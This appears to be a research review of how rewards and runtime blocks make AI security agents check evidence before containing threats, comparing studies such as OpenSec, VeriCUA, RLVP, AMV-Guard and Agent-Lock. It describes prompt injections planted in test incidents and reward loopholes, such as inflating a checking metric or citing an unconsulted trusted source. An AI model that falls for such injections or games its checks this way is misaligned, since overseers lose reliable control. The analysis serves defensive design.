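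The public data don't fit this explanation. Mode B had the highest recall of the four, which Sahay and colleagues credit to its reward design, but its heavier false-positive penalty should make the agent more reluctant to contain.

Mode D's results also make it harder to attribute the gap between Modes A and B to their penalties. Mode D's noise averages zero, so if its other values match Mode C's, the same strategy is best in both. Yet on the simulated attacks, Mode D had much higher precision and much lower recall than Mode C, so training alone can apparently produce differences of that size.

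### A fair comparison with an evidence gate

These studies show that penalties can make agents act less often, or produce fewer false positives but miss more attacks. They don't show whether penalties make agents investigate before acting, because in each study the agents had nothing to find, they had no way to investigate, or the study didn't report whether they investigated.

CAGE Challenge 2 would be a good setting for a direct test because researchers could use Le and Stadler's scores to check whether their agents had trained well enough. They would need to add false alarms and make Analyse sometimes wrong. If Analyse were perfect, an agent that followed its results would never restore a clean machine after checking. An extra penalty for unchecked errors would then affect that agent exactly as a larger penalty for all false positives would, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects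 of the two penalties.

The test needs at least four rewards:

- accurate penalties for outcomes
- the same penalties, with a larger one for every false positive
- the same penalties, with the increase only for unchecked false positives
- the accurate penalties plus a bonus for confirmed containment

The second reward is the important control because, without it, an apparent benefit of the gate could come from larger penalties for mistakes. The second reward should make agents more hesitant to restore a machine after a check that points to an attack, because the check might be wrong. The third reward avoids this hesitation, so it should lead to fewer missed attacks than the second if the gate works as intended.

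The researchers should tune each reward equally and train agents on it at least 25 times. They should score every agent on the accurate outcome penalties alone, and report missed attacks, the time to containment and the share of restores that followed an Analyse of the same machine. A second test should contain more false alarms than training did, because a gate is most likely to help there, according to the earlier calculations. If agents trained only on outcomes did as well in that test, the designer could leave the gate out.

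## Measurements of whether security agents check before they contain

The CAGE studies don't report how many restores followed a check of the same machine. Barnes reports the equivalent figure for language models defending a simulated network. The main results, from February 2026, cover eight general-purpose models that had no training in the simulator, so they show how a model may already behave before a designer chooses a reward. Barnes also trained a much smaller model, with poor results, and proposed making the check part of the reward.

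### The simulated incident

Every episode is a real incident. The attacker is a language model, but fixed rules limit it to moves that make sense at each stage of the attack. The last stage is an attempt to copy out the company's data.

Some of the evidence is unreliable. Each log entry, alert or email has a trust level (untrusted, corroborated or verified) and a record of its source. Every episode also contains a *prompt injection*, text the attacker planted to manipulate the agent. Some injections are crude commands to ignore previous instructions, while others look like ordinary security advisories or log entries.

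The reward has four parts. The containment part (+1 or −0.5, with no penalty for a missed attack) and the deduction of 0.1 per step also appear in the payroll example. The OpenSec (2026) leaderboard lists the cap on false-positive penalties as 1.0 for each type of action. The agent also earns 1 for each correct detail in its final report and loses 0.5 for each detail it leaves unknown. It loses 2 each time it falls for an injection.

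Before the cap applies, one more containment raises the expected reward if it has more than a 40% chance of being correct. At 40%, the expected gain of 0.4 equals the expected false-positive penalty of 0.3 plus the 0.1 step penalty. An agent can therefore score well despite many false positives. In the first version of the results, GPT-5.2 had the highest average reward of four models (3.46) and at least one false positive in 97% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average reward (2.76) and the fewest episodes with a false positive (72%). Barnes warns against relying on the total reward when deciding whether to deploy an agent.

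The injection penalty may also discourage investigation. It applies when an agent has read the planted text and then makes a tool call containing something that appeared only there, such as a machine's name. As worded, this rule covers log queries as well as containment. An agent that searched the logs to check a planted claim could lose 2 points, while an agent that never opened the planted item would avoid the penalty. Barnes sensibly made the penalty depend on exposure, because human analysts can't avoid reading material that attackers control. Applying it only to containment actions would keep the exposure condition without penalizing agents for checking.

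### What the evidence-gated action rate counts

The evidence-gated action rate (EGAR) is the share of containments an agent makes after fetching trusted evidence that mentions the target. If an agent isolates a machine called host-42 without first fetching such evidence, the action counts as unchecked, even if host-42 is compromised.

This measure only requires an agent to look at evidence, so one broad log query could count as a check on every machine named in the results. But an agent that reasons correctly from untrusted evidence gets no credit.

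Barnes ran each model through 40 episodes of standard difficulty. The false-positive column gives the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. The last column gives the number of wrong containments for each correct one.

| Model | EGAR | Episodes with a false positive | Episodes with any containment | Average step of first containment | Wrong per correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 92.5% | 100% | 9.8 | 0.39 |
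| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.6% | 97.5% | 100% | 7.8 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54.2% | 65.0% | 92.5% | 9.0 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.9% | 57.5% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.0% | 62.5% | 10.6 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 82.5% | 100% | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35.2% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 4.3 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.7% | 45.0% | 52.5% | 10.6 | 0.69 |

Five of the eight models took most of their containment actions without first fetching trusted evidence about the target. The models are no longer current, so the table doesn't show how today's agents behave.

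The OpenSec leaderboard ranks models by EGAR and uses the false-positive rate only to break ties, which are rare when EGAR is reported to a decimal place. Sonnet 4.6 therefore ranks first despite making a mistake in 37 of 40 episodes. Kimi K2.5 ranks last, although it shares the lowest false-positive rate.

Small differences between models mean little. With 40 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 45% runs from about 31% to 60%. Results for the same model also changed between the first version of the paper and the later one. The share of episodes in which Sonnet 4.5 contained something fell from 85% to 62.5%, and its false-positive rate fell from 72% to 45%. Barnes found during development that models were less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic sources and trust labels, so the simulator's design can change the results.

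The evaluation used each provider's default settings, so not all the models reasoned before acting. Kimi K2.5 used 264 of 285 tokens for reasoning, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 used none. Some of the differences in the table may come from those settings.

### Why more checking went with more false positives

Across the eight models, EGAR and the false-positive rate rise together, with a correlation of about 0.78. This doesn't show that checking leads to mistakes or fails to prevent them. EGAR is a share of actions, whereas the false-positive rate is a share of episodes, and an agent that acts more often has more chances to produce a false positive in an episode.

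Suppose 28% of an agent's containments are wrong, and the mistakes are independent. If the agent contains two targets per episode, about 48% of its episodes will include at least one false positive. If it contains four, about 73% will, even though its judgement is just as good.

The models differed greatly in how often they acted. Kimi K2.5 contained nothing in 19 of its 40 episodes, so those episodes couldn't include a false positive. It made at least one mistake in 18 of the other 21 (86%), slightly above GPT-5.2's 82.5%. The correlation with EGAR drops to about 0.52 if episodes without any containment are excluded. With eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five.

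The table's last column allows a fairer comparison with EGAR because both count actions. For Sonnet 4.6, 0.39 wrong containments per correct one means about 28% of its containments were wrong. The share was 17% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 41% for Kimi K2.5, 44% for Opus 4.6 and about 30% for the rest. The correlation between this share and EGAR is about 0.1, so models that checked more often were not clearly more or less accurate. But a comparison of eight models that differ in many other ways can't establish how checking affects accuracy.

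These averages also don't show whether the wrong containments were the unchecked ones. About 28% of Sonnet 4.6's containments were unchecked and about 28% were wrong. If these were almost exactly the same actions, its checks worked nearly perfectly, but if they were entirely different actions, every unchecked containment was right and the checks did no good.

Opus 4.6's results rule out the first possibility for that model. About 37% of its containments were unchecked, but 44% were wrong. Even if every unchecked containment was wrong, the other 7% were wrong despite a check, which is at least one in ten of its checked containments. This assumes that both figures pool the actions from all 40 episodes. An agent can therefore meet a requirement to check first and still disconnect the wrong machine.

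Barnes has published step-by-step records of all 320 episodes, including each containment and its target. Comparing the error rates of checked and unchecked containments within each model would be much more informative than comparing the models' averages. It still wouldn't prove that checking caused any difference, because a model may check more often when a case is hard.

### What prompts an unchecked containment

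Barnes found that GPT-5.2 repeatedly made the same mistakes, isolating the machine involved in the attacker's move across the network and blocking harmless domains with names like billing.example.com and hr-portal.com. All eight models began every scenario in nearly the same way, by querying the logs, opening an alert and then an email.

Barnes concludes that the models follow security procedures memorised in their original training. If so, GPT-5.2 contains the kinds of target that often matter in attacks without working out which ones matter in the current one. Barnes also suggests that later training for helpfulness doesn't reward models for holding back when they are unsure. This second explanation is more speculative, since most of the developers don't publish their training methods.

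The repeated mistakes are consistent with a memorised procedure. A low EGAR is weaker evidence of one, because a containment also counts as unchecked when the agent relied on untrusted evidence. In one typical episode, GPT-5.2 encountered the planted text at step 3 and began containing at step 4. It may have been following a memorised procedure or acting on the planted text. The difference matters to designers because an agent that believes planted text needs to get better at judging sources, and making it read more might not help. Running the same incidents without the injections would help separate the two explanations.

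The injections that resembled ordinary security material were the most effective. They succeeded in 45% of episodes with Opus 4.6 and 42.5% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 15–25% for the other six models. Crude commands succeeded in at most 7.5% of episodes for any model. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest EGAR. An agent that reads more may encounter more planted text, so each extra check may add risk as well as delay. But these two models also acted in every episode, which gave them more opportunities to use a planted name. GPT-5.2 acted in every episode too, and the realistic injections succeeded in only 25% of its episodes, so frequent action can't fully explain the difference.

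### Investigating until it is too late

Sonnet 4.5 had a lower false-positive rate, but in 15 of its 40 episodes it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report without containing anything. The attacker reached the final stage, copying out the data, in all 15.

An agent that never contains anything has a false-positive rate of zero, so the rate is only useful alongside a measure of missed attacks. EGAR doesn't account for missed attacks either, because it leaves out episodes without any containment. A model could raise its EGAR by acting only in the easiest cases.

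Even when Sonnet 4.5 acted, it was often late. In the typical episodes Barnes compares, GPT-5.2 took its first containment action while the attacker was still using the stolen credentials and had not yet reached another machine. Sonnet 4.5 waited until step 11, which let the attacker advance two stages and reach the data.

Barnes attributes the two models' different false-positive rates to how long they investigated, but the wider table doesn't support a general link between longer investigation and fewer false positives. Sonnet 4.6 waited until step 9.8 on average to contain anything and had a false positive in 92.5% of episodes. GPT-5.2 Codex started containing at step 4.3 and had the smallest share of wrong containments of all eight models. An agent can investigate for a long time without examining the target it eventually contains, and it can sometimes find the right evidence quickly.

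We also don't know how well a human analyst would do with the same evidence and 15 steps. Barnes set the thresholds for calling a model "partially calibrated" from the tested models' behavior, without a human baseline. If experienced analysts also made a mistake in half the episodes, the results would reflect the difficulty of the incidents more than the models' lack of restraint.

### Training a small model on the original reward

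Barnes trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the four-part reward, which didn't depend on whether the agent had checked first.

| Measure | Trained model |
|---|---|
| Episodes with any containment | 75% |
| Episodes with a false positive | 70% |
| True targets correctly contained | 47.5% |
| Episodes in which it fell for an injection | 37.5% |
| Episodes in which it submitted a report | 25% |

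The model made a mistake in 93% of the episodes in which it contained something, and it contained fewer than half of the true targets. It also gave up the reward for a correct report in three quarters of the episodes.

In the first version of the paper, Barnes concludes that the model had learned to act less often but not more accurately. In a later version, he concludes that it acted more often and less accurately. The trained model's scores are the same in both versions, and only those of Sonnet 4.5, the comparison model, changed. The trained model's 75% containment rate was below Sonnet 4.5's original 85% but above its later 62.5%.

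Neither comparison can show what the training did, because Sonnet 4.5 is a different and much larger model. Barnes needed to compare the trained Qwen model with the same model before training, but neither version gives the untrained model's scores.

The training method may have contributed to the poor result. Barnes used Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), a relative of GRPO that compares the attempts in a group on each part of the reward separately, then combines the results. This prevents two attempts from looking identical because different gains and losses add up to the same total. But a small difference in one part can then count as much as a large difference in another.

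In the payroll server example, suppose half of the attempts isolate the server at once and half read the logs first. If the server is clean, isolating it at once loses 0.5 for the false positive but saves 0.1 by avoiding a step. After GDPO scales the two parts separately, isolating at once gets −1 for containment and +1 for efficiency. If the parts have equal weight, these cancel, and the agent learns nothing from its mistake. If the server is compromised, both approaches earn the same containment reward, so only the efficiency part differs, and it rewards isolating at once.

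In this example, GDPO never favours investigating first, although the reward does whenever the chance of compromise is below 80%. The report part of the reward should encourage investigation, because an agent needs evidence to describe the attack correctly. That incentive is weak for a model that submits a report in only a quarter of its episodes.

### Making the check part of the reward

Barnes draws three lessons for reward design from these results. Training should penalize missed attacks only after the agent has learned to choose the right targets. It should expose the agent to crude injections before realistic ones. The reward should also include EGAR, with a bonus for containing a target after fetching trusted evidence about it and a penalty for containing one without such evidence.

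Barnes expects the last change to teach the agent to verify before acting. It would probably raise EGAR, because the untrained models already check before some containments and not others. They should therefore check more in some attempts at the same incident than in others, and training could use that difference. The agent in *Teaching a 1.5B LLM to be a SOC Analyst*, by contrast, had stopped investigating altogether.

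A separate reward for checking would also correct the problem with GDPO in the payroll example. If the server is compromised, the advantage from checking would cancel the advantage from saving a step, and if it is clean, checking first would have the higher total advantage. The agent would then have no reason to prefer guessing, even if the bonus and penalty were small.

It is much less certain that the agent would make fewer mistakes. Among the eight models, a higher EGAR was not associated with a smaller share of wrong containments. As Barnes words the proposal, the agent also earns the bonus for any checked containment, even if the target turns out not to be compromised.

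That wording can give the agent a higher score for isolating a server it knows to be healthy than for closing the case. Suppose the agent reads the payroll server's logs and finds that the server is clean. Closing the case gives a total of −0.2, while isolating the server anyway gives −0.7 plus the bonus. The two choices score the same if the bonus is 0.5, and isolating the server scores higher if the bonus is any larger.

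The cap on false-positive penalties makes this worse. After two wrong isolations, the agent has reached the cap of 1.0 for that type of action, so a third lowers its score only by the 0.1 penalty for the extra step. If the bonus for checking first is more than 0.1, the agent then gains from another wrong isolation as long as it has checked. If one broad log query counts as a check on several machines, the agent doesn't need to check each one separately.

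The designer can remove this shortcut by giving the bonus only when the containment is correct, as a gate on finding would, or by dropping the bonus and keeping a penalty for unchecked errors. The designer could also count a check only when the evidence bears on whether that target is compromised. Otherwise the agent could raise its EGAR by running a broad query at the start of every episode, and the measure would no longer show whether it had investigated properly.

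Barnes's plan to delay the penalty for missed attacks makes sense for an agent that contains too much. A penalty of 1 for each missed target changes the best strategy in the same way as doubling the reward for a correct containment. Ignoring step penalties, an agent with no way to check should isolate a machine under the present reward when the chance of compromise is above one third. The new penalty lowers that threshold to one fifth. The agent already forgoes a reward of 1 each time it misses a target, though Barnes argues that without this later stage, an agent that has learned restraint would have nothing pushing it to contain every threat. The extra penalty is useful if the forgone reward is too small to reflect the harm of a missed attack.

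Barnes also proposes starting with supervised training on successful attempts, then using reinforcement learning with EGAR in the reward. This could give the small model better investigations to build on, particularly since its reports were often missing. But an attempt can succeed by a lucky guess, so the designer should choose examples in which the evidence supports the action and the outcome is good.

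### A training run with a reward for gating

One training run came close to testing the proposal. Featherless' *OpenSec GDPO 4B* (2026), a hosting service's description of the trained Qwen model, lists five parts of the reward: attribution, containment, gating, efficiency and reporting. It doesn't define "gating", but the term suggests a reward for gathering evidence before acting. The run seems to differ from the one in the paper, which used four reward parts and produced a model that contained something in only 75% of episodes.

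This time there are scores for the model before training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with any containment | 97.5% | 100% |
| Blast radius | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| Average reward | 2.720 | 3.238 |

Barnes calls the measure of wrong containments *blast radius*, and the eight-model table gives it as the number of wrong containments per correct one. On that definition, the share of containments that were wrong fell only slightly, from about 34% to 33%. Featherless adds that EGAR rose modestly, though not statistically significantly, and that the false-positive rate increased. According to the description, this suggests a greater tendency to contain things without better judgement about which things to contain.

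The result is roughly what the eight-model table and the shortcut would suggest, but it is weak evidence against the proposal. Training barely changed how often the model checked, so the run didn't test how its mistakes would change if it checked much more. The gating reward may have been too small, or the other parts of the reward may have outweighed it. There is also no matching run without the gating reward, and such a run might have produced an even lower EGAR or more false positives.

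The higher average reward isn't enough to show that the model checks before it contains a threat, because part of the gain could come from submitting more reports, which the new reward encouraged and the earlier model rarely did.

The original Qwen model contained something in 97.5% of episodes before training. If it would have done the same under the earlier run's settings, then training reduced the rate to 75% in that run. The claim in the paper's first version that the model learned to act less often would then be correct, although it was based on a comparison with Sonnet 4.5.

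## Controlled experiments on checking before deciding

Researchers outside network defence have tested ways to make an agent check before acting, using better-controlled experiments than the OpenSec training runs. Some experiments change the training reward. Others leave the model unchanged and add software that blocks an action until the agent has checked it.

### A judge that can decide at once or send a probe

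Wang and colleagues built VeriCUA to judge whether AI agents that operate desktop software have completed tasks such as adding speaking notes to every slide of a presentation. When an agent finishes, the judge gets its actions and latest screenshots, which may not show what matters, such as the contents of a saved file. The judge can give a verdict straight away or first send a probe, a second model that inspects the live computer and reports back. It can send the probe at most twice, for up to 15 steps each time.

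The training reward depends on the verdict and on whether the judge sent the probe.

| Verdict | Without a probe | After a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

This is a gate on looking, because any use of the probe counts as a check. Suppose the judge is right with probability p without a probe and with probability q after one. The average rewards are:

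- deciding at once: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7
- deciding after a probe: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Deciding at once therefore earns more when

p > (q + 0.4) ÷ 1.7

If the judge is right 90% of the time after a probe, the limit is about 0.76. The judge should probe at p = 0.7, where probing earns 0.60 and deciding at once earns 0.49, but not at p = 0.95, where deciding at once earns about 0.92.

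At p = 0.99, VeriCUA's judge earns 0.98 for deciding at once and at most 0.70 for probing first. With the +1.5 bonus from Cybersec OpenEnv, probing first would earn more even at this value of p.

The table has a small loophole. A probe reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict, so probing can earn more even when it doesn't make the judge more accurate. If p and q are equal, probing earns more whenever both are below 0.57. At 0.50, for example, probing earns 0.20 and deciding at once earns 0.15. A judge choosing between two verdicts should be right at least half the time, so the loophole affects only the hardest cases.

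Admitting uncertainty scores worse than a wrong guess. After a check, a verdict with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.20 on average, while an unresolved one loses 1.0. That makes some sense for VeriCUA, whose verdicts serve as rewards for training other agents, but the same rewards would train a security agent to guess whether to isolate or clear a server when it should call an analyst. A verdict that is right with probability a earns a − 0.3 on average after a check, so the agent would learn to hand over any checked case it was less than 80% sure about if doing so earned 0.5.

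Wang and colleagues couldn't train the judge with GRPO, which requires several attempts from the same starting point. The probe can change the computer's state, and rerunning the original agent may not recreate the starting state. They instead compared each verdict's reward with the rewards for other tasks in the same batch, using one average and one standard deviation for the whole batch. A large penalty therefore still counts for more than a small one, unlike under GRPO in the payroll example.

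### What training changed

The judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained in two stages. It first imitated about 1,270 records of a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, reaching correct verdicts. It then learned from its own attempts, which were scored with the reward table. The next table shows how often the verdicts agreed with an automated test of the outcome. GPT-5.4, which is larger than the trained judge, received two worked examples in its prompt.

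| Judge | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Mobile tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompted only | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% |
| Small model after imitation | 79.41% | not reported | not reported |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% |
| GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.40% | 66.25% | 58.50% |

Imitation produced 5.68 of the 8.27 points gained on desktop tasks, before the reward table was used, and reinforcement learning added the other 2.59. Each judge assessed 414 recorded attempts four times. If all those verdicts were independent, the standard error of the 2.59-point gain would be about 1.4 points, so chance could explain a good part of it.

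On desktop tasks, the trained judge was barely more accurate than GPT-5.4, but its probe used 56.9% fewer tokens. Across the three sets of tasks, the reduction ranged from 47.6% to 59.8%. The judge trained only on desktop tasks, so the four-point gain on mobile tasks suggests that some of what it learned carries over, though the gain on web tasks was only 1.25 points.

The judge also learned to ask for more useful evidence. In the task about speaking notes, it asked the probe to find a slide without notes, since one such slide would prove failure. GPT-5.4 asked for every slide to be compared and never reached a verdict. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, the probe directed 61.9% of its actions towards relevant evidence under the trained judge, compared with 47.6% under GPT-5.4.

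When Wang and colleagues took the probe away from the trained judge, its agreement on desktop tasks fell to 74.09%. The drop shows that the judge relied on the probe, but it may overstate the value of the probe's evidence. A judge that had learned to request a probe could answer "uncertain" when it couldn't get one, which counts as a disagreement. A judge trained without a probe might also have made better use of the screenshots.

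Wang and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts to train another agent. The judge tried to send the probe in only 4.28% of cases, and 81.4% of its verdicts agreed with the automated test. Under the reward table, checking this rarely can earn more than checking every time. A judge that never probes and is right 81% of the time earns about 0.68 per verdict, while one that always probes and is right 90% of the time earns 0.60. A judge that could recognise doubtful cases and probe only those could earn still more.

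An error rate near one in five would be far too high for an agent that disconnects servers. Raising the limit from 0.76 to 0.95 would require a penalty of 7 for an unchecked error, ten times the penalty in VeriCUA.

Training on the judge's verdicts modestly improved the agent. Given four attempts at each of 280 tasks, the agent solved 132 at least once, compared with 128 for an agent trained on the untrained judge's verdicts and 123 for the original agent.

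None of these results isolates the effect of the gate, because Wang and colleagues gave every judge the same reward table. They varied the training stages, the number of times the judge could send the probe and the size of the probe model. A judge rewarded +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, whether or not it sent the probe, might have become just as accurate.

### Experiments that change the reward

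*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared rewards for agents carrying out simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The tasks had rules such as "verify a precondition before acting" and "read before you change anything". Breaking a rule didn't affect whether the agent completed the task, so rewarding completion alone gave it no incentive to comply.

In the gated version, a program compared each action with the rules, penalizing actions that broke a rule and rewarding checks that a rule required. The agent also saw a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, and the extra rewards shrank once it complied reliably. Agents trained only to complete tasks solved them but broke rules in nearly every episode. Those trained with the full method complied in almost 100% of episodes and still solved most tasks. The result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

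This is much stronger evidence that a gated reward can make an agent check first than the OpenSec or Cybersec results are. It doesn't show that the agent makes better decisions. Li and Shi chose rules that had no effect on success, whereas the payroll server's logs are worth reading because they might show that the server shouldn't be isolated.

Another test of the method used TerminalBench, where agents run real commands inside isolated computers. A penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database, reduced them from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Agents succeeded on about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the noise. Agents with the penalty also took about three times as many productive actions, so they hadn't avoided harm by doing nothing. But this penalty applies to harmful actions whether or not the agent checked first, so the result supports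 accurate penalties for outcomes as much as it supports gates.

Several of the other experiments produced failures that the earlier calculations predict:

- **A penalty with no reward for success.** In theorem proving, an agent penalised for errors and rewarded for nothing else stopped making progress in all three training runs. Its best strategy was not to try.
- **A check the agent never attempts.** In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone scored zero. Adding one scripted demonstration led to perfect results on new versions of the task.
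- **A rule that doesn't fit the task.** In an airline-booking simulation, a general rule to confirm before acting taught the agent to avoid making bookings and changes at all. More specific rules, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this. But agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained only on the outcome.

The access-file result fits the earlier suspicion that the evidence bonus in Cybersec OpenEnv might have changed nothing by itself.

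Li and Shi also replaced the rule-checking program with a copy of the agent's own model. The copy caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of other actions. With the copy, agents completed none of the tasks and averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 with the program. A security designer should therefore, where possible, use the record of tool calls rather than a model's judgment to decide whether the agent investigated properly.

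In a software-repair experiment, agents rewarded for running tests and making edits ran several times as many tests but fixed almost no bugs. The model was probably too weak for the task.

### Blocking risky actions until a check

A *runtime block* is software that sits between the agent and its tools and can stop an action. It works on any model, including one not trained for the task.

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team from VeriCUA's, tested such a block for agents that act on stored information. For example, an agent can reasonably send a routine letter to a customer address it stored two months ago, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. Their system, AMV-Guard, identifies the facts each action relies on and estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. It runs a check only if the result could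 change the decision by enough to justify the check. It then allows the action, refuses it or has the agent make a new plan.

The team derived when each choice is best. Suppose an address has a 20% chance of being wrong, a check is right 90% of the time and costs 0.1, and refusing to ship costs 1. The agent should then:

- ship without checking if sending the item to the wrong address would cost less than 2
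- check first if it would cost between 2 and 32
- refuse without checking if it would cost more than 32

At the highest stakes, checking isn't worthwhile because even a successful confirmation leaves a 2.7% chance that the address is wrong. For an irreplaceable server, the agent would call an analyst instead of running another unreliable query.

The next table shows results from 2,000 controlled cases. The total loss combines the harm from bad decisions with a weighted penalty for the checks.

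| Policy | Harmful actions | Average checking cost | Safe actions completed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 14.20% | 0 | 85.80% | 0.68 |
| Always check | 0.55% | 14.25 | 84.05% | 0.89 |
| Choose the checks in advance | 1.10% | 3.75 | 77.35% | 0.46 |
| Choose again after each result | 1.20% | 4.01 | 81.50% | 0.42 |

Checking everything reduced harm the most, but the checks added so much loss that the total was higher than for never checking. The selective policies removed more than nine tenths of the harm, and their checks added less than a third as much loss as checking everything. They also refused more safe actions than always acting did. The policy that chose again after each result completed 4.3 percentage points fewer safe actions, and the policy that chose all its checks in advance completed 8.45 points fewer.

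A separate test on ToolSandbox, a simulator of phone and messaging tools, shows why running checks isn't enough. Always acting caused harm in 66.67% of cases. Always checking still caused harm in 23.67%, partly because that policy could proceed without weighing the risk left after unreliable checks. AMV-Guard took no harmful actions that its checks should have caught, and it used fewer resources for checking. Harm still occurred in 7.03% of all episodes, mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task or planned the wrong action.

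These results depend on good estimates of how likely each fact is to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues used the raw confidence scores, the block let harmful actions through in 65.83% of cases, almost as often as with no block. Correcting the scores with a tenth of the available training data reduced this to 3.40%, and using a quarter or more reduced it to zero. Ding and colleagues found a similar problem in question answering, where their model's stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to past answers cut the error to about 3 points. A security team would need past alerts with known outcomes to make the same correction.

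A simplified version of AMV-Guard did less well in AppWorld, a simulator with a wider range of apps. Harmful actions fell from 18.95% to 7.89%, but task success also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. Checking everything lowered task success further, to 11.0%.

### Requiring evidence before containment

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a system that can block an agent's actions during incident response. The agent has to submit each action in a fixed format that names the target and the evidence for acting. Agent-Lock then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a human. It never lets the agent isolate or shut down the most critical machines, such as those that manage logins. For other high-impact actions, it requires evidence from a trusted source.

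Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, with five runs of each. An unrestricted GPT-4 agent took a wrong or destructive action 14% of the time in cases with unusual but harmless activity, and 22% of the time in cases with planted instructions or misleading logs. Agent-Lock reduced both figures to zero. It also refused 6% of valid actions, and the share of real threats the agent dealt with fell from 98% to 94%.

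Requiring the right format did little by itself, lowering the two error rates only to 10% and 18%. Checking the source of the evidence seemed to matter more. Of the ten incidents that contained instructions planted by an attacker, the attack succeeded in eight without the source check and in none with it.

That last result doesn't fit well with the others. The unrestricted agent failed in 22%, or about three, of the 15 incidents with planted instructions or misleading logs, so it seems odd that Agent-Lock without one of its checks would fail in eight. Addington doesn't explain the difference. With so few incidents, the results support the general idea more than any particular number.

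An agent may also be able to cheat the rule by naming a trusted source that it never consulted. In Addington's sample code for blocking an internet address, Agent-Lock reads the source of the evidence from the agent's own proposal, so it would not catch the false claim unless it also looked up the log entry. EGAR avoids this problem by using the record of what the agent fetched.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter system, Agent-C, which records every tool call and its result. Before a customer-service agent can open an order, for example, the record has to show that the agent looked up the customer and that the customer owns the order. A failed lookup doesn't count. If the agent tries to skip the step, Agent-C makes it choose again.

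With Agent-C, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task completion also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Part of the increase in completion may come from how it was measured, since a task counted only if the agent followed the rules. Still, the results show that blocking an agent needn't make it less useful if it can easily carry out the missing check.

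Other blocks have done much worse on this point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites results in which a block caught up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. For example, a security agent that is blocked from isolating the wrong server may still fail to find the server it should isolate.

### Checking whether an action is valid

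Some checks that block actions don't require evidence that the action is justified. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a quick check of whether a command is valid, meaning that the program exists, the syntax is correct and the program accepts the options. Across 9,930 commands, the check caught 95.8% of invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The program and syntax tests alone caught half the invalid commands with no false alarms. A typical check took about 2.6 milliseconds.

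The study also looked at edits to computer code. When edits identified their targets by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, 99.1% changed the wrong lines without an error message. Edits that quoted the text to replace almost always failed safely when the text no longer matched. A cautious version that refused ambiguous matches made one unnoticed error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

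The same risk exists in containment. An agent that isolates a machine by its network address might isolate the wrong one if the network has since reassigned that address. Requiring the machine's name as well would let the software detect the mismatch. But this kind of check would still approve a correctly written command to isolate a healthy payroll server. Althoubi also separates such checks from the question of whether an action is right, and leaves that question to other safeguards.

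### Choosing between a reward and a block

A block applies regardless of what the agent has learned. If a rule forbids agents from isolating a login server, even a badly trained or manipulated agent can't do so, as long as the block works and covers every route to the action. A reward only makes such behaviour less likely. After training, Li and Shi's agents still ran about two destructive commands in every three episodes.

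A block depends on someone writing the rule in advance, and Addington acknowledges that a missing rule leaves a gap. AMV-Guard identifies the relevant facts automatically, but it can't check any it misses. When Wang and colleagues tested this identification step on new types of data, harmful actions got through in 15.19% of cases.

A fixed rule can also require a check when checking is harmful. In the earlier example of the fast-moving attack, a rule against isolating without a check would force the agent to look first, even though isolating at once was better. In reward terms, such a rule works like a fixed penalty too large for any benefit to outweigh. A reward like VeriCUA's can teach the agent to skip a check it doesn't need, although the designer would also have to include the harm from delay in the reward.

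AMV-Guard shows that a block can be selective too. One experiment kept the action and the evidence the same and varied only how serious a mistake would be. The system checked 0% of low-severity cases, 15.8% of medium-severity cases and 62.8% of high-severity cases. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-severity cases, while a version that ignored severity allowed them in 64.2%. But a selective block relies on estimates of probability and harm, so it lacks the simple guarantee of a fixed rule.

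A designer can use both methods. *SiLR* (2026), which concerns agents that control power grids, uses one automated check both to block actions and to produce training rewards. For incident response, a fixed block makes most sense for a short list of machines whose loss would be disastrous. Rewards suit the larger number of ordinary machines, where the agent needs to weigh the risk of a mistake against the risk of delay.

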